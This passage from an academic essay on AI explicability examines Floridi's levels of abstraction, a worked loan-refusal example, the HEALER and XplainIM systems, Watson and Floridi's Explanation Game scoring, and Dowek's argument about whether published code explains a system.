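To avoid such failures, Floridi and colleagues propose that designers choose an LoA that fulfils the purpose of the explanation and is appropriate to the system and its receivers. Designers should then deliver the explanation with arguments that are "rationally and suitably persuasive" for those receivers. They should also make sure that anyone who receives the system's outputs can, by default, find out the system's goal.

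Floridi and colleagues derive the last requirement from autonomy. Hospital staff who know that a camera system classifies their hand hygiene can look for a reasonable way to avoid it. Knowing a system's goal can also help when explaining how it works would not. One project in their sample reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medicine. A patient may have no use for an explanation of how the software times its prompts, but she can understand that its purpose is to remind her and that she is free to ignore it.

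"By default" leaves room for exceptions. In one study, researchers let students believe that a bot was a human course assistant, because they feared the students would otherwise ask it simpler questions. Floridi and colleagues think a project's scientific value can justify hiding the goal temporarily, and they refer designers to the existing rules on consent in experiments with people.

### Three explanations of one refusal

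The loan case shows what the rule requires in practice. Suppose that the bank's engineers have fitted a small trained model to the past decisions of its loan officers, with this result:

log-odds of approval = 2.0 − 5 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.1 × (years employed) − 0.8 × (missed payments)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a log-odds of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The bank approves an application if the probability is 0.5 or more. The applicant spends 0.45 of her income on debt payments, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her log-odds are

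2.0 − 5 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 − 2.25 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.85

and her probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 0.30, so the bank refuses her. If nothing else changed, she would have needed a ratio r for which 1.4 − 5r is at least zero, which means 0.28 or less.

The applicant, the engineer and the regulator want to know different things about this refusal.

| Receiver | Purpose | Observables |
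|---|---|---|
| Applicant | to correct her file or improve her next application | monthly debt payments, monthly income, their ratio, years employed, missed payments, the ratio she needed, the decision |
| Engineer | to check that the trained model works as intended | the three inputs, the contribution of each, the constant, log-odds, probability, threshold |
| Regulator | to find unfair patterns and the person who must answer for them | district, debt ratio, years employed, missed payments, refusal rate, the manager responsible |

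The bank could write to the applicant:

> We refused your application because your debt payments are high for your income. Our records show payments of £1,080 a month and an income of £2,400, which is a ratio of 0.45. With two years in your job and one missed payment, you needed a ratio of 0.28 or less, which at your income means payments of no more than £672 a month. Please tell us if any of these figures is wrong. Our system estimates whether our loan officers would have approved your application, not whether you would repay the loan.

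The engineer's version can be much shorter:

> The model adds a constant of +2.0, −2.25 for debt ratio, +0.2 for years employed and −0.8 for missed payments. The total is a log-odds of −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30, below the threshold of 0.5. With no missed payments, the log-odds would be −0.05 and the probability 0.49, so the result would not change.

The regulator needs facts about many applicants, and the figures for the two districts here are invented:

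> Among applicants with a debt ratio of 0.30 and one missed payment, the bank refused 30% in district A and 60% in district B. The model does not use district as an input. It approves applicants with these finances if they have spent at least three years in their job, which 70% of them had in A and 40% had in B. The head of consumer lending approved the inputs and the threshold.

All three explanations are true of the same trained model, but they are not interchangeable. The applicant can check the income the bank recorded. If a clerk typed £2,400 instead of £4,200, her real ratio is about 0.26 and the bank should have approved the loan. The engineer would not notice this error, because a ratio of 0.45 would not look odd. Neither the applicant nor the engineer could discover the difference between the districts, because district is not among their observables. The regulator can see that difference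 and ask whether the bank has a good reason to count years in a job, but her explanation would not help an applicant decide what to do next.

The last two sentences of the applicant's letter give the system's goal. Without them, she would probably assume that the bank had predicted whether she would repay. She might then try to prove that she is a reliable borrower, when the system was only reproducing the habits, good or bad, of the bank's loan officers.

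Even after the bank has chosen a purpose and a receiver, it still has choices to make. The letter tells her to reduce her payments by £408 a month. But if the missed payment dropped off her record, she would need a ratio of only 0.44, which she could reach by paying £24 a month less. She could also keep the same debts and wait until she had been in her job for ten and a half years. An applicant who needs the money this spring will want the first answer, while one who can wait would much prefer the second. The letter is correct, but an applicant who could have waited may reasonably feel that it misled her. The purpose "to improve her next application" was too vague to determine which observables the bank should include.

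The letter also conflicts with another of the seven recommendations, that designers should, where appropriate, limit knowledge of how inputs affect outputs so that people cannot manipulate predictions. Floridi and colleagues cite the worry of the data scientist Rayid Ghani that a police officer whose record is close to triggering a warning could behave carefully until the count resets. An applicant who knows the figure of 0.28 could also move a debt into her husband's name for a month. Floridi and colleagues accept that their recommendations can conflict and must be balanced case by case. Here the balance seems to favour the letter, because most ways of lowering the ratio, such as paying off a debt, are what a lender should want. The argument for secrecy is stronger when an input is easy to change and has little to do with what it is supposed to indicate.

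### HIV education among homeless young people

The 2020 paper's main example of choosing an LoA is HEALER, a program that helps homeless shelters in Los Angeles spread information about HIV. In *HEALER*, Yadav, Kamar and colleagues (2016) report that homeless young people are about ten times as likely to become infected with HIV as those with stable homes. Shelters train a few of them in day-long sessions as "peer leaders", who pass on what they learn to their friends. A shelter can train only three to six people at a time, so it has to choose them well.

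HEALER builds a map of friendships from Facebook contacts and recommends whom to invite to each session. Its recommendations are designed to maximise the number of young people expected to hear about HIV prevention over the whole series. It plans several sessions ahead using uncertain information about who is friends with whom and who has already heard, and revises the plan after each session using what the shelter has learned.

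The shelter officials were surprised by its choices. According to Floridi and colleagues, the researchers considered three LoAs for explaining them:

1. The first used the program's utility calculations, which show how much better it is to invite one person than another. The officials might misunderstand these or find them irrelevant. Such figures also explain little, since they mostly repeat that the best choice was the best and state by how much.
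2. The second used connections in the friendship network. The officials assumed that the best-connected young people would spread the information furthest, but the best group often consists of less well-connected people.
3. The third focused on "pedagogic purpose". Floridi and colleagues write that the researchers eventually chose this one after testing different explanations on users.

The officials' assumption about well-connected people can fail, though it is a natural one. Suppose Kim has five friends, Lee has four of the same friends, and Sam has two friends in a separate group. If the shelter trains Kim and Lee, who have the most friends, they can tell only five others, because Lee adds nobody new. If it trains Kim and Sam, they can tell seven.

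The effect seems to be large in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (Yadav, 2018) reports that new algorithms improved on the existing method by about 160% in three pilot studies in Los Angeles. The pilots involved 173 homeless young people, and the existing method was to pick the people with the most friends (Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, 2018, *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization*).

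The 2020 account describes the third LoA inconsistently. Floridi and colleagues first say that the researchers chose an LoA about pedagogic purpose. They then write that the researchers considered leaving out the utility calculations, even though these are what "actually underlies the decisions", and justifying the choices by concepts familiar to the officials, such as the centrality of the recommended young people in the network. Centrality is a fact about connections, so it belongs to the second LoA. That LoA had failed because the officials already believed in centrality and HEALER's choices did not fit that belief. If the shelter had told the officials that it was inviting Sam because of his central position, they could have seen on the map that Lee had more friends.

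A truly pedagogic LoA might have had observables such as which groups have already heard the lesson and which peer leaders could pass it on to the others. The explanation "Sam knows people whom nobody else can reach" is about as easy to understand as "Sam is popular". It leaves out the uncertain friendships and the later sessions, but it is close to the real reason for the program's output.

The researchers' publications also make it doubtful that they had chosen an LoA by 2016. The abstract of the chapter that Floridi and colleagues cite, *POMDPs for Assisting Homeless Shelters* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2016), mentions only "first steps" towards explaining HEALER's solutions. In their demonstration paper of the same year, Yadav and colleagues were still planning an explanation system. They had built a game in which people picked the two most influential members of a network, and hoped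 to learn from it which intuitions an explanation would have to address. They acknowledged that the results might show that no explanation was needed. According to both publications, the officials found HEALER's recommendations counter-intuitive, whereas Floridi and colleagues write that it was the explanations. If the recommendations surprise people, a more familiar explanation may only hide the reason they need to hear.

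### What the researchers built

Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2017) write in *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms* that the 2016 chapter mainly argued that explanations were needed and offered no practical solution. Their explanation system, XplainIM, treats HEALER as a black box. They generated 100 small artificial networks and recorded HEALER's choice of two people in each, along with twenty random choices. They then trained decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, to tell HEALER's choices from the others using features of the network, such as how many friends the chosen people have.

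The researchers left out features they considered too complicated to explain, such as marginal gain, roughly the number of extra people that one more choice would reach. Marginal gain is the feature that distinguishes Sam from Lee.

They also scored each tree for how easily people could understand its features. To get these scores, they asked online workers to calculate the features for a new network and compared the answers with the correct values. The number of friends came out as the easiest of the features they report. They then looked for trees that maximised

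F1 + α × I

where F1 measures how well a tree recognises HEALER's choices, I is its interpretability score, and α sets how much interpretability counts. A larger α favours trees that are easier to understand and less accurate. The trees they kept had F1 scores between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, where 1 would be perfect.

When a user prefers a different pair of people from the one HEALER chose, XplainIM finds a decision tree that classifies HEALER's pair as optimal and the user's as suboptimal, then fills in a template. The resulting explanation gives the value of some feature for each pair and states that an optimal solution must have a value above or below some threshold. The researchers tested this on about 200 online workers rather than shelter officials. About 8.5% of workers given one of the two shorter kinds of explanation went on to find HEALER's choice, compared with 4% of those given none.

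This system chooses a definite level of abstraction, and its observables belong to the network. But the thresholds come from the tree, and HEALER never used them. The explanation gives a pattern that HEALER's choices tend to show, but the template's wording turns it into a condition that every optimal choice must meet. An official who applied the rule exactly to next year's group could still choose badly.

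### Persuasion and accuracy

Floridi and colleagues ask for persuasive arguments because they believe explanations create trust and trust leads people to adopt useful systems. They have a point, since even a very good recommendation does not help spread information about HIV if the shelter ignores it. But an explanation can also persuade officials to trust a system they would not trust if they knew how it worked, and that trust is not worth having.

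XplainIM's design shows how this can happen. Yadav and colleagues define an explanation system as a function that takes a network, the algorithm's choice and the user's choice, and returns a text explaining why the algorithm's choice is better. They assume that the user is wrong. If an official prefers Lee because she knows that Sam has just left town, the system can only produce an argument for Sam. They also suggest switching to a more interpretable tree when a user remains unconvinced. Because more interpretable trees are generally less accurate, a sceptical official may get a less accurate account of the algorithm than a trusting official would.

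The bank faces the same temptation. It could tell the applicant, "We refused your application because you missed a payment," even though it would have refused her without the missed payment. She would probably find this explanation persuasive, because she remembers missing the payment and feels that it was her fault. She would also be less likely to complain than if the bank had told her that she was too poor for the loan. The missed payment was real and did lower her score, but it lowered the log-odds by only 0.8, compared with 2.25 for her debts. If it left her record next month and she applied again with the same debts and income, the bank would refuse her again.

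The word "rationally" in the design rule is presumably meant to exclude this kind of letter. It excludes flattery and threats, but a rational argument can start from a false or misleading premise, and the applicant cannot check the bank's premises. Floridi and colleagues should have added that the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it must describe what actually produced the output.

Floridi's method offers part of a test, because in a gradient of abstractions the abstract description must allow everything the detailed one allows. Suppose a loan officer generalises from the bad letter and tells people that nobody with a missed payment gets a loan. At the engineer's LoA, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.20, two years in her job and one missed payment has log-odds of 0.4, so the bank approves her. The officer's rule excludes a case that the detailed description allows, so the two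 do not form a gradient. The claim that HEALER always picks the people with the most friends fails in the same way, since it rules out the choice of Kim and Sam.

An explanation can leave things out and still pass this test. The letter about debts doesn't mention the constant of 2.0, but nothing in it contradicts the formula. So a designer can simplify an explanation for its receiver without making it unfaithful. The test is weak, though, as the wine shop showed. A letter that said only "we considered your debts, your employment and your payment history" would also pass. The test rules out some false explanations, but the designer still has to make sure that the rest are informative.

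### Correctness in other definitions of explanation

Computer scientists who have tried to define explanation agree with Floridi and colleagues that it depends on the receiver, but they put more weight on whether the receiver ends up with a correct understanding. Bohlender and Köhl say that something explains an aspect of a system to a target group if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand that aspect. They distinguish faithful explanations, which carry real information about the system, from made-up stories, and understanding from the mere feeling of having understood. On their definition, the letter about the missed payment does not explain the refusal at all, even if the applicant is satisfied with it.

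Their definition does not mention purpose, so it helps less than the five-part scheme in choosing between the two true answers the bank could give, one for the applicant who needs the money now and one for the applicant who can wait. Both applicants belong to the same target group, and both answers would help them understand the refusal.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger include both elements in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026). To give engineers a common standard for systems that explain themselves, they first compare four earlier definitions of explanation and build their own from three of them. In their first version, an explanation is information that contributes to a representative person's understanding of something, in a given context and with a given aim. They call this aim the explanation's "goal", which corresponds to what Floridi and colleagues call its purpose. They then list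 nine requirements, including that the receiver can understand the explanation, that its timing can be adapted to them, and that it can be derived from provably correct models of the system and its context.

One example from Leue and colleagues is an ambulance driver who approaches a junction he can't see clearly and asks the traffic system for the quickest safe way through. If the answer is wrong, it hardly matters how well it suits him. They conclude that the definition should include correctness, and revise it to require "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding.

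The demand for proof is too strong for many AI systems. The bank can meet it because anyone can check the letter against a formula with three inputs. HEALER works from friendships that may not exist, and experts supplied the probabilities for the doubtful ones. An explanation could report HEALER's calculation accurately and still be wrong about who knows whom. Leue and colleagues admit that models of a system's context always idealise, so it is odd that their definition requires proof. It would be enough to require that an explanation report the calculation faithfully and identify which inputs are guesses.

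Their other addition, that the contribution to understanding be measurable, is more useful to designers. The bank could show its letter to test readers and ask whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had never missed a payment. Most readers of the letter that gives the missed payment as the reason would answer yes, and the formula shows that they would be wrong. If the bank asked only whether they found the letter convincing, it might well send it.

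## A formal account of explanation as a game between two players

In *The Explanation Game*, a 2021 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Watson and Floridi build a formal theory around test questions like the one about the missed payment. To answer critics who had complained that success in explaining is too subjective to measure, they describe an idealised game in which two players work together to explain one output of a trained model. They score each explanation on accuracy, simplicity and relevance.

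### The players and their moves

Alice wants an explanation and Bob helps her. In the loan case, Alice could be the refused applicant and Bob an adviser who can submit test applications to the bank's system. Alice can't follow the workings of the trained model, which Watson and Floridi call f. Bob knows what its inputs are and can easily try any valid combination of them. He wants to teach Alice to predict how f would treat applications similar to hers.

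Before the game starts, Alice has to supply:

- the output she wants explained, and the output she expected or wanted instead
- a level of abstraction (LoA)
- the actions she is considering, and how much she would value the result of each
- some hypotheses about what caused the output, with a probability for each

The alternative output matters because Bob needs it to know what to look for. Suppose a trained model classifies a handwritten 1 as a 7, and Alice wants to know why the output was not 1. Bob could truthfully answer that the figure has no closed loops, but this explains only why the output was not 8 or 9.

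A round then goes roughly like this:

1. Bob translates the inputs and outputs of f into the observables of Alice's LoA. For the handwritten figure, he might turn pixels into curves and edges.
2. He queries f many times and fits an approximation, g, that uses only those observables.
3. Alice asks Bob what g would predict if some observable had a different value, for example if the figure had a horizontal line through it. From many such answers she forms her own approximation of g, called h.
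4. She updates the probabilities of her hypotheses and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

If she isn't satisfied, the players can start another round with different inputs, including a different LoA. An applicant who has learned how her debts affected the decision may suspect that her district mattered too, and ask for an LoA that includes it. If f does not use district, Bob needs outside data to estimate how district relates to the inputs f uses. Watson and Floridi admit that this leaves him "essentially back to square one", because he now has to model part of society as well as a computer program.

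### Three scores

Two of the scores are average errors. For an approximation m and a set of n test cases z₁, …, zₙ, the average error is

R(m, Z) = (1/n) × [L(m, z₁) + … + L(m, zₙ)]

where L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R is simply the proportion of mistakes. Bob can also give more weight to cases close to Alice's own.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
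|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R(g, Z_f) | how often Bob's approximation gets the trained model wrong |
| Simplicity | R(h, Z_g) | how often Alice gets Bob's approximation wrong |
| Relevance | E[u(a\*, C) \| E] | how much Alice expects to gain from her best action, a\*, given what she has learned |

In the last formula, u is the value Alice puts on each result, C is her set of hypotheses and E is her evidence. Watson and Floridi multiply relevance by −1 and call the result irrelevance, so that lower is better, as it is for the two errors. They count an explanation as satisfactory if all three numbers stay within limits that the players set beforehand.

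An explanation needs to be more than accurate. Bob could explain why a neural network labelled a photograph "cat" by writing out the network's formula without error, with a hundred layers and a million parameters in each, and Alice would still not understand why. In this theory, an explanation's simplicity depends on how well Alice has learned to use it, not on the number of terms in a formula.

Bob wants Alice to be able to predict f, but neither error directly measures how well she can. If the players count mistakes over the same cases, Alice can be wrong about f only where she is wrong about g or where g differs from f, so her error rate on f is at most the sum of the two errors.

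### The bad bank

Watson and Floridi introduce relevance with the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. The law forbids discrimination by race but not by wealth. Alice, who is black and poor, asks why she was refused, and the bank cites her finances. This is true, in the sense that the bank would have lent to her if she had been rich. But she would much rather know that it would also have lent to her if she had been white.

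There are four kinds of applicant, and the bank refuses only those who are both black and poor. "The bank refuses the poor" is wrong about poor white applicants, and "the bank refuses black people" is wrong about rich black applicants. Each explanation therefore has an error of 0.25, and Alice can learn either perfectly. To separate them, Watson and Floridi suppose that suing is worth 5 to her if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, while not suing is worth 0. She starts with a probability of 0.5 for each cause, and either explanation raises the cause it names to 0.9. The expected value of suing is then

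- after the explanation about wealth: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
- after the explanation about race: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

After the first she would not sue, so its relevance is 0. The second has a relevance of 4.4 and wins.

The example makes a good case for considering what the receiver wants to do. But Bob could give a better explanation: the bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy, and Alice is neither. This explanation has no errors, fits in a sentence and reveals the racial rule. Watson and Floridi leave it out because they treat wealth and race as rival hypotheses, although Alice's race and her lack of wealth were both necessary for the refusal.

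A more serious problem with the formula for relevance is that it gives higher scores to explanations that make Alice hopeful. Suppose another bank refuses everyone who is poor, whatever their race. The true explanation persuades Alice not to sue and has a relevance of 0. If Bob instead says something so vague that she learns nothing, she still gives each cause a probability of 0.5 and expects suing to be worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2. The vague explanation scores higher, even though it leads her to sue and lose. It would be better to value her chosen action using the best evidence available to Bob rather than her beliefs after hearing the explanation. The true explanation would then score 0 and the vague one −1.

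### The Pareto frontier

One explanation Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other explanation dominates. Any explanation that improves on one of these on one score must do worse on another.

Suppose Bob has four explanations of the applicant's refusal, all at the same LoA. The scores in this table are invented.

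| Explanation | Bob's error | Alice's error | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table for debts, years in job and missed payments | 0.00 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Rule about debts and years in job | 0.04 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Rule about debts | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Rule about missed payments | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The rule about debts dominates the rule about missed payments because it is just as easy to learn, more accurate and more relevant. The other three explanations are on the frontier. Among them, the points table is the most accurate, the rule about debts is the easiest to learn, and the rule about debts and years in job is the most relevant because it shows the applicant that she could simply wait.

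Watson and Floridi give the three scores equal weight but allow for other weightings. One way to apply them is to calculate a cost for each explanation,

cost = a × (Bob's error) + b × (Alice's error) − relevance

and choose the lowest. The weights a and b express how much the applicant minds each kind of error.

| Her priority | a | b | Points table | Debts and years | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
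| No special priority | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | **−2.1** | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Something easy to learn | 10 | 50 | 17.0 | 3.9 | **1.0** | 4.5 |
| As few errors as possible by Bob | 100 | 5 | **−1.0** | 0.75 | 7.75 | 29.25 |

Each explanation on the frontier is the best choice under some priority. The rule about missed payments is never the best choice, because the rule about debts scores better under every priority.

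An explanation can be on the frontier and still not be good enough. If the applicant insisted on a relevance of at least 5, none of the four would be satisfactory. The players would then have to relax the limit or start a new round.

Watson and Floridi use the scores to answer the charge that anything goes in an account so dependent on the receiver. At any given LoA, they write, there is a unique ordering of explanations by accuracy, simplicity and relevance. This is true of each score separately, but Alice must choose weights before she can use all three to rank the explanations on the frontier. They concede that explanations at different LoAs may be incommensurable, so she may not be able to use the scores to choose between LoAs. Still, the rule about missed payments is worse than the rule about debts whatever weights she chooses, which is enough to answer the charge.

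### What the convergence result guarantees

Watson and Floridi state three conditions under which the players are almost certain to reach the frontier:

- The types of approximation that Bob and Alice use have finite VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of cases that approximations of that type can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points on a page but not for any four, so their VC dimension is 3.
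- The data determine a single answer to each question about what would happen if an observable changed.
- Alice is rational, and revises her probabilities consistently as evidence comes in.

The first condition ensures that the errors Bob and Alice measure approach the true ones as they collect more answers. The first and second together ensure that Alice learns the right thing, and the third ensures that she has a best action. If every step within a round runs in polynomial time, the whole round does too, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

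The exception is the translation into Alice's LoA, which Watson and Floridi say may be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for it in general. If Bob tried every subset of p inputs, he would have 2ᵖ translations to consider, or about 1.1 trillion for a lender with 40 inputs. He has to narrow them down to those that might interest Alice, and Watson and Floridi say the best way to do this depends on the context. The guarantee therefore applies only after someone has made the choice that the informal design rule was supposed to guide.

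Even then, the guarantee is modest, because Bob always fits the most accurate approximation of a given type. He therefore finds one end of the frontier and may miss explanations that are slightly less accurate but much easier to learn. Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), lets Bob try several types of approximation in each round, which gives Alice more to choose from. It also broadens the second condition to cover all the questions the players ask, including Bob's queries to f.

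### Accuracy and faithfulness

Because the game scores accuracy, it largely supplies the faithfulness requirement that the informal rule lacked. It also penalises vagueness, since nobody could predict a decision from a letter that only listed what the bank had considered.

An explanation can predict a classifier's outputs accurately without being faithful to how it works. Watson and Floridi describe an image classifier that labelled every horse in its training data correctly but failed on new pictures. It had learned to look for a small watermark that appeared on all the horse photographs in the training data and on no others. The explanation "it recognises the animal's shape" would predict the labels in the training data perfectly, but it would be false. Bob could expose the error by pasting the watermark onto a picture of a cow, if he could run the classifier on his own pictures.

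Companies often use intellectual property law to keep people from querying their systems or even learning what the inputs are. American courts use a proprietary program, COMPAS, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had to reconstruct it from records of its scores, and later researchers with the same data disagreed with them about how far it relied on race. Watson and Floridi set such cases aside and assume free access to the system.

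### What the game asks of Alice and Bob

Watson and Floridi raise the objection that no loan applicant could supply everything the game requires of Alice. They reply that idealisations are useful in science, that Alice can begin with vague inputs and refine them, and that "Alice" may be a team of people and machines. An applicant with a lawyer and some software might come close to meeting the requirements, but most applicants have neither. For them, the game is more useful as a standard for judging explanations than as a procedure to follow.

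In his thesis, Watson adds that Alice's values can come from a simple ranking of the possible results. But a ranking is not enough to calculate expected values. In the bad bank example, Alice prefers winning a lawsuit to not suing, and not suing to losing. With values of 5, 0 and −1, she should sue if the probability of racism is above 1/6. With values of 1, 0 and −5, which give the same ranking, she should sue only if that probability is above 5/6.

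The thesis also considers what happens when someone else asks for an explanation of what Alice has learned. Watson compares this to a game of telephone, in which each new pair of players adds errors. This doesn't trouble him, because each game ends when its Alice has what she needs. It is a practical problem for a bank, where an engineer may explain the system to a compliance officer, who then briefs the person who writes to the applicant.

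Bob's loyalty to Alice may be the least realistic assumption, because the bank usually writes the explanation and has an interest in avoiding a lawsuit. For future work, Watson and Floridi propose a version in which Bob competes with a third player, Carol, who serves opposing interests. Alice then chooses between their explanations. The thesis suggests another version, in which Bob has preferences of his own. Either would be closer to the situation of someone a bank has just turned down.

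### Later work

Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, turned relevance into a working method. An ordinary Shapley value is the share of a prediction that belongs to one input, so that

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d

where φ₀ is a baseline, normally the average prediction, and the other terms are the shares of the d inputs. His example is Ruth, an applicant in a German credit dataset. The trained model gives her a probability of 0.73, just below the 0.74 she needs. The average is 0.70, so the ordinary values add up to 0.03 and explain why she did slightly better than average, which is no help to someone whose application has failed.

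Watson instead compares Ruth with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her loan, about double their average, hurt her application, while the amount she asked for helped slightly. She can use this explanation because she wants to buy a house quickly and would rather change the terms of the loan than save more. In another example, two patients have identical medical data but different tastes in food. The method gives most weight to body mass index for the patient who would accept a low-fat diet, and to blood pressure for the one who would accept a low-carbohydrate diet.

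Watson wrote the preferences in these examples himself, and he admits that exact values and probabilities may not be available in practice. He also discusses the risk that users will keep changing the comparison group until they get the explanation they want. He replies that sometimes no suitable group exists, that small groups give visibly unstable results, and that people should have to state which group they used. This disclosure matters most when the bank chooses the group, since it could pick one that makes its decision look reasonable.

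Cope and McBurney (2023), in *Towards a Formal Model of Explanation*, also treat explaining AI as a cooperative game for two players, and complain that the receiver is "suspiciously absent" from most discussions. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) addresses a problem similar to Bob's translation step. It defines the task as learning a mapping from a system's inputs to representations that the machine and a specific person can use to communicate. Engineers can train and test this mapping, though they still need to find out what that person understands.

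*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) challenges earlier formal theories more fundamentally, arguing that they built in features of good explanation that they could have derived. It assumes only that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, usually causal ones, and argues that several hallmarks of explanation follow from how people converse. If that is right, a theorist might not need to stipulate separate scores for simplicity and relevance, because a cooperative speaker would already aim at both. But a bank that hopes to avoid a lawsuit is not a cooperative speaker, so a regulator would still find explicit scores useful.

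## Whether publishing code makes an AI system explicable

Publishing a bank's source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers carry out, would do very little for most refused applicants. A bank that found it too much trouble to tailor its explanations could still publish the code and say that anyone who wants to know how the system works can read it. If explicability required only that, a bank with nothing to hide could easily satisfy it.

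It is hard to find anyone who explicitly claims that publishing code makes an AI system explicable. Robbins, who criticizes the principle of explicability, takes it to require giving the considerations behind a decision, which a bank could do without showing anyone its code. Morley and colleagues summarize explicability as the demand that AI be "explainable, accountable and understandable", and write that machine learning raises concerns about people at least as much as about code.

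Weaker claims about code are common, though. Racoceanu, Ounissi and Kergosien (2022), in an article on explicability, mention access to source code as an example of transparency, meaning total visibility. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) lists the release of code and training data among the forms of "global" explanation, which is an account of how a whole system works. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a review that Floridi co-wrote, report that researchers often cite open-source software as critical to helping the public cope with complex algorithms. Policy writers use "transparency" and "explicability" loosely, so a reader could easily conclude from such claims that publishing the code is enough to make a system explicable. That conclusion is therefore better treated as a tempting mistake than as any particular critic's position.

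### The case for code

The best argument for publishing code is that code is exact. Any explanation in ordinary language leaves something out, and a bank that fears complaints can choose what to leave out, as in the letter that blamed a missed payment. The full code omits nothing about the program, so anyone who has it and the same input can normally run it and get the same output.

In *Explanation* (2023), the French logician Gilles Dowek offers a definition that seems to support this argument. He starts with a clerk who refuses a customer a loan and owes the customer an explanation. Two people can rely on a shared informal sense of what counts as an explanation, but if a computer has to generate it, programmers need a definition.

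His first candidate is a proof. Long multiplication proves that 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668 but doesn't explain why, and it is hard to see what there is to explain. But when the product is a row of fours, as in 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444, there seems to be something to explain. The reason is that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111, so multiplying by 9 and then by any digit gives that digit repeated nine times, and 36 is 9 × 4. This proof establishes a general fact and then applies it to the case. A clerk does the same when she says that the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor, and that this one has none.

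Logicians can treat the proof of a general statement as an algorithm that turns any particular case into a proof of that case. Dowek therefore defines an explanation as an algorithm and an input that, when the algorithm is run on it, produces a proof of whatever needs explaining. By this definition, the bank's program and the applicant's file would together explain why she was refused.

But Dowek sees that the definition is too broad. A forecast of 19°C for Tokyo also comes from an algorithm and an input, the sensor data, but nobody can learn from them why it will be 19°C and not 18°C, because the calculation is too long to follow. He concludes that explanation comes in degrees, and that a program gives a deeper explanation the shorter it is and the faster it runs. He puts machine learning in the same class as the forecast. Suppose a program labels a picture "dog" because the picture is closer,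 on average, to the dog pictures in a database than to the cat pictures. Each stored picture contributes a little to the result, but nobody can combine these contributions into a reason such as the shape of the muzzle.

So the definition that seemed most favourable to publishing code supports it only for short, quick programs, such as one that applies the guarantor rule. Dowek points out that even then, an explanation doesn't make a decision right. A bank that openly refused people because of their eye colour would be completely transparent, but its decisions would still be wrong.

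Dowek suggests, as a possible cut-off, that a program and its input explain a statement only if together they are shorter than the statement. (He takes the idea from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it.) This does not work for single decisions. "The bank refused this application" is a very short statement, and almost any rule plus the applicant's file would be longer. The cut-off would therefore exclude the guarantor rule, which Dowek regards as a clear case of an explanation. It makes more sense for a list of ten thousand applications and their outcomes, where one short rule could replace all the recorded decisions.

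### Code without weights

The length of the code is also a poor guide to how well anyone can understand a trained model, because almost everything that matters may be in the weights. The following lines of Python are enough to decide a loan application with a weighted sum:

```
def decide(inputs, weights, constant):
    score = constant
    for x, w in zip(inputs, weights):
        score = score + w * x
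    return "approve" if score >= 0 else "refuse"
```

The program starts with a constant, adds each fact about the applicant multiplied by its weight, and compares the total with zero. It is short and fast, so it might look like a deep explanation by Dowek's standard. The applicant from the earlier loan example has a debt ratio of 0.45, two years in her job and one missed payment. Here are the program's results for her under three sets of weights, first the bank's and then two invented sets.

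| Constant | Weight on debt ratio | Weight on years in job | Weight on missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −5 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.85 | refuse |
| 2.0 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.50 | approve |
| 2.0 | −1 | 0.1 | −3 | −1.25 | refuse |

The code is identical in all three rows, but she gets the loan only in the second, and the reasons for refusal differ between the first and third. With the bank's weights, as the engineer's explanation showed, the missed payment doesn't affect the result. With the third set, she would be refused even if she paid off every debt, but would be approved easily without the missed payment. Someone with only the code couldn't tell her which of these situations she was in, or even whether the bank had refused her.

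The same is true of a neural network. Its code is longer because it has to arrange the sums in layers and apply a nonlinear function to the results, but engineers can change all its decisions by retraining it on new data, without altering a line of code. Dowek could reply that the weights are part of the program or its input and so count towards the length. That seems right, and it means that a bank that publishes only the code has published only part of what he would call an explanation.

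Suppose the bank publishes the weights as well: −5, 0.1 and −0.8. The size of a weight depends on the unit of its input, so the applicant can't conclude from these numbers that her debts count about six times as heavily as a missed payment. If the bank had recorded her debt ratio as a percentage, 45 instead of 0.45, the weight would be −0.05 and every decision would be the same. To learn anything useful, she has to multiply each weight by her own figure and then work out which changes would have moved the total above zero. The bank's letter did this for her. The EU's Court of Justice similarly regards a bare algorithm as an inadequate explanation.

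### Code as one level of abstraction

In Floridi's terms, the code and weights describe the system at one LoA among several, but they don't quite amount to an LoA by themselves, because an observable needs a stated meaning as well as a set of values. The program above has variables called `x` and `w`, and nothing in it indicates that the first `x` is a debt ratio. Until somebody supplies these meanings, a reader has typed variables but no observables. Real programs usually have more helpful names and comments, but programmers write these for other programmers.

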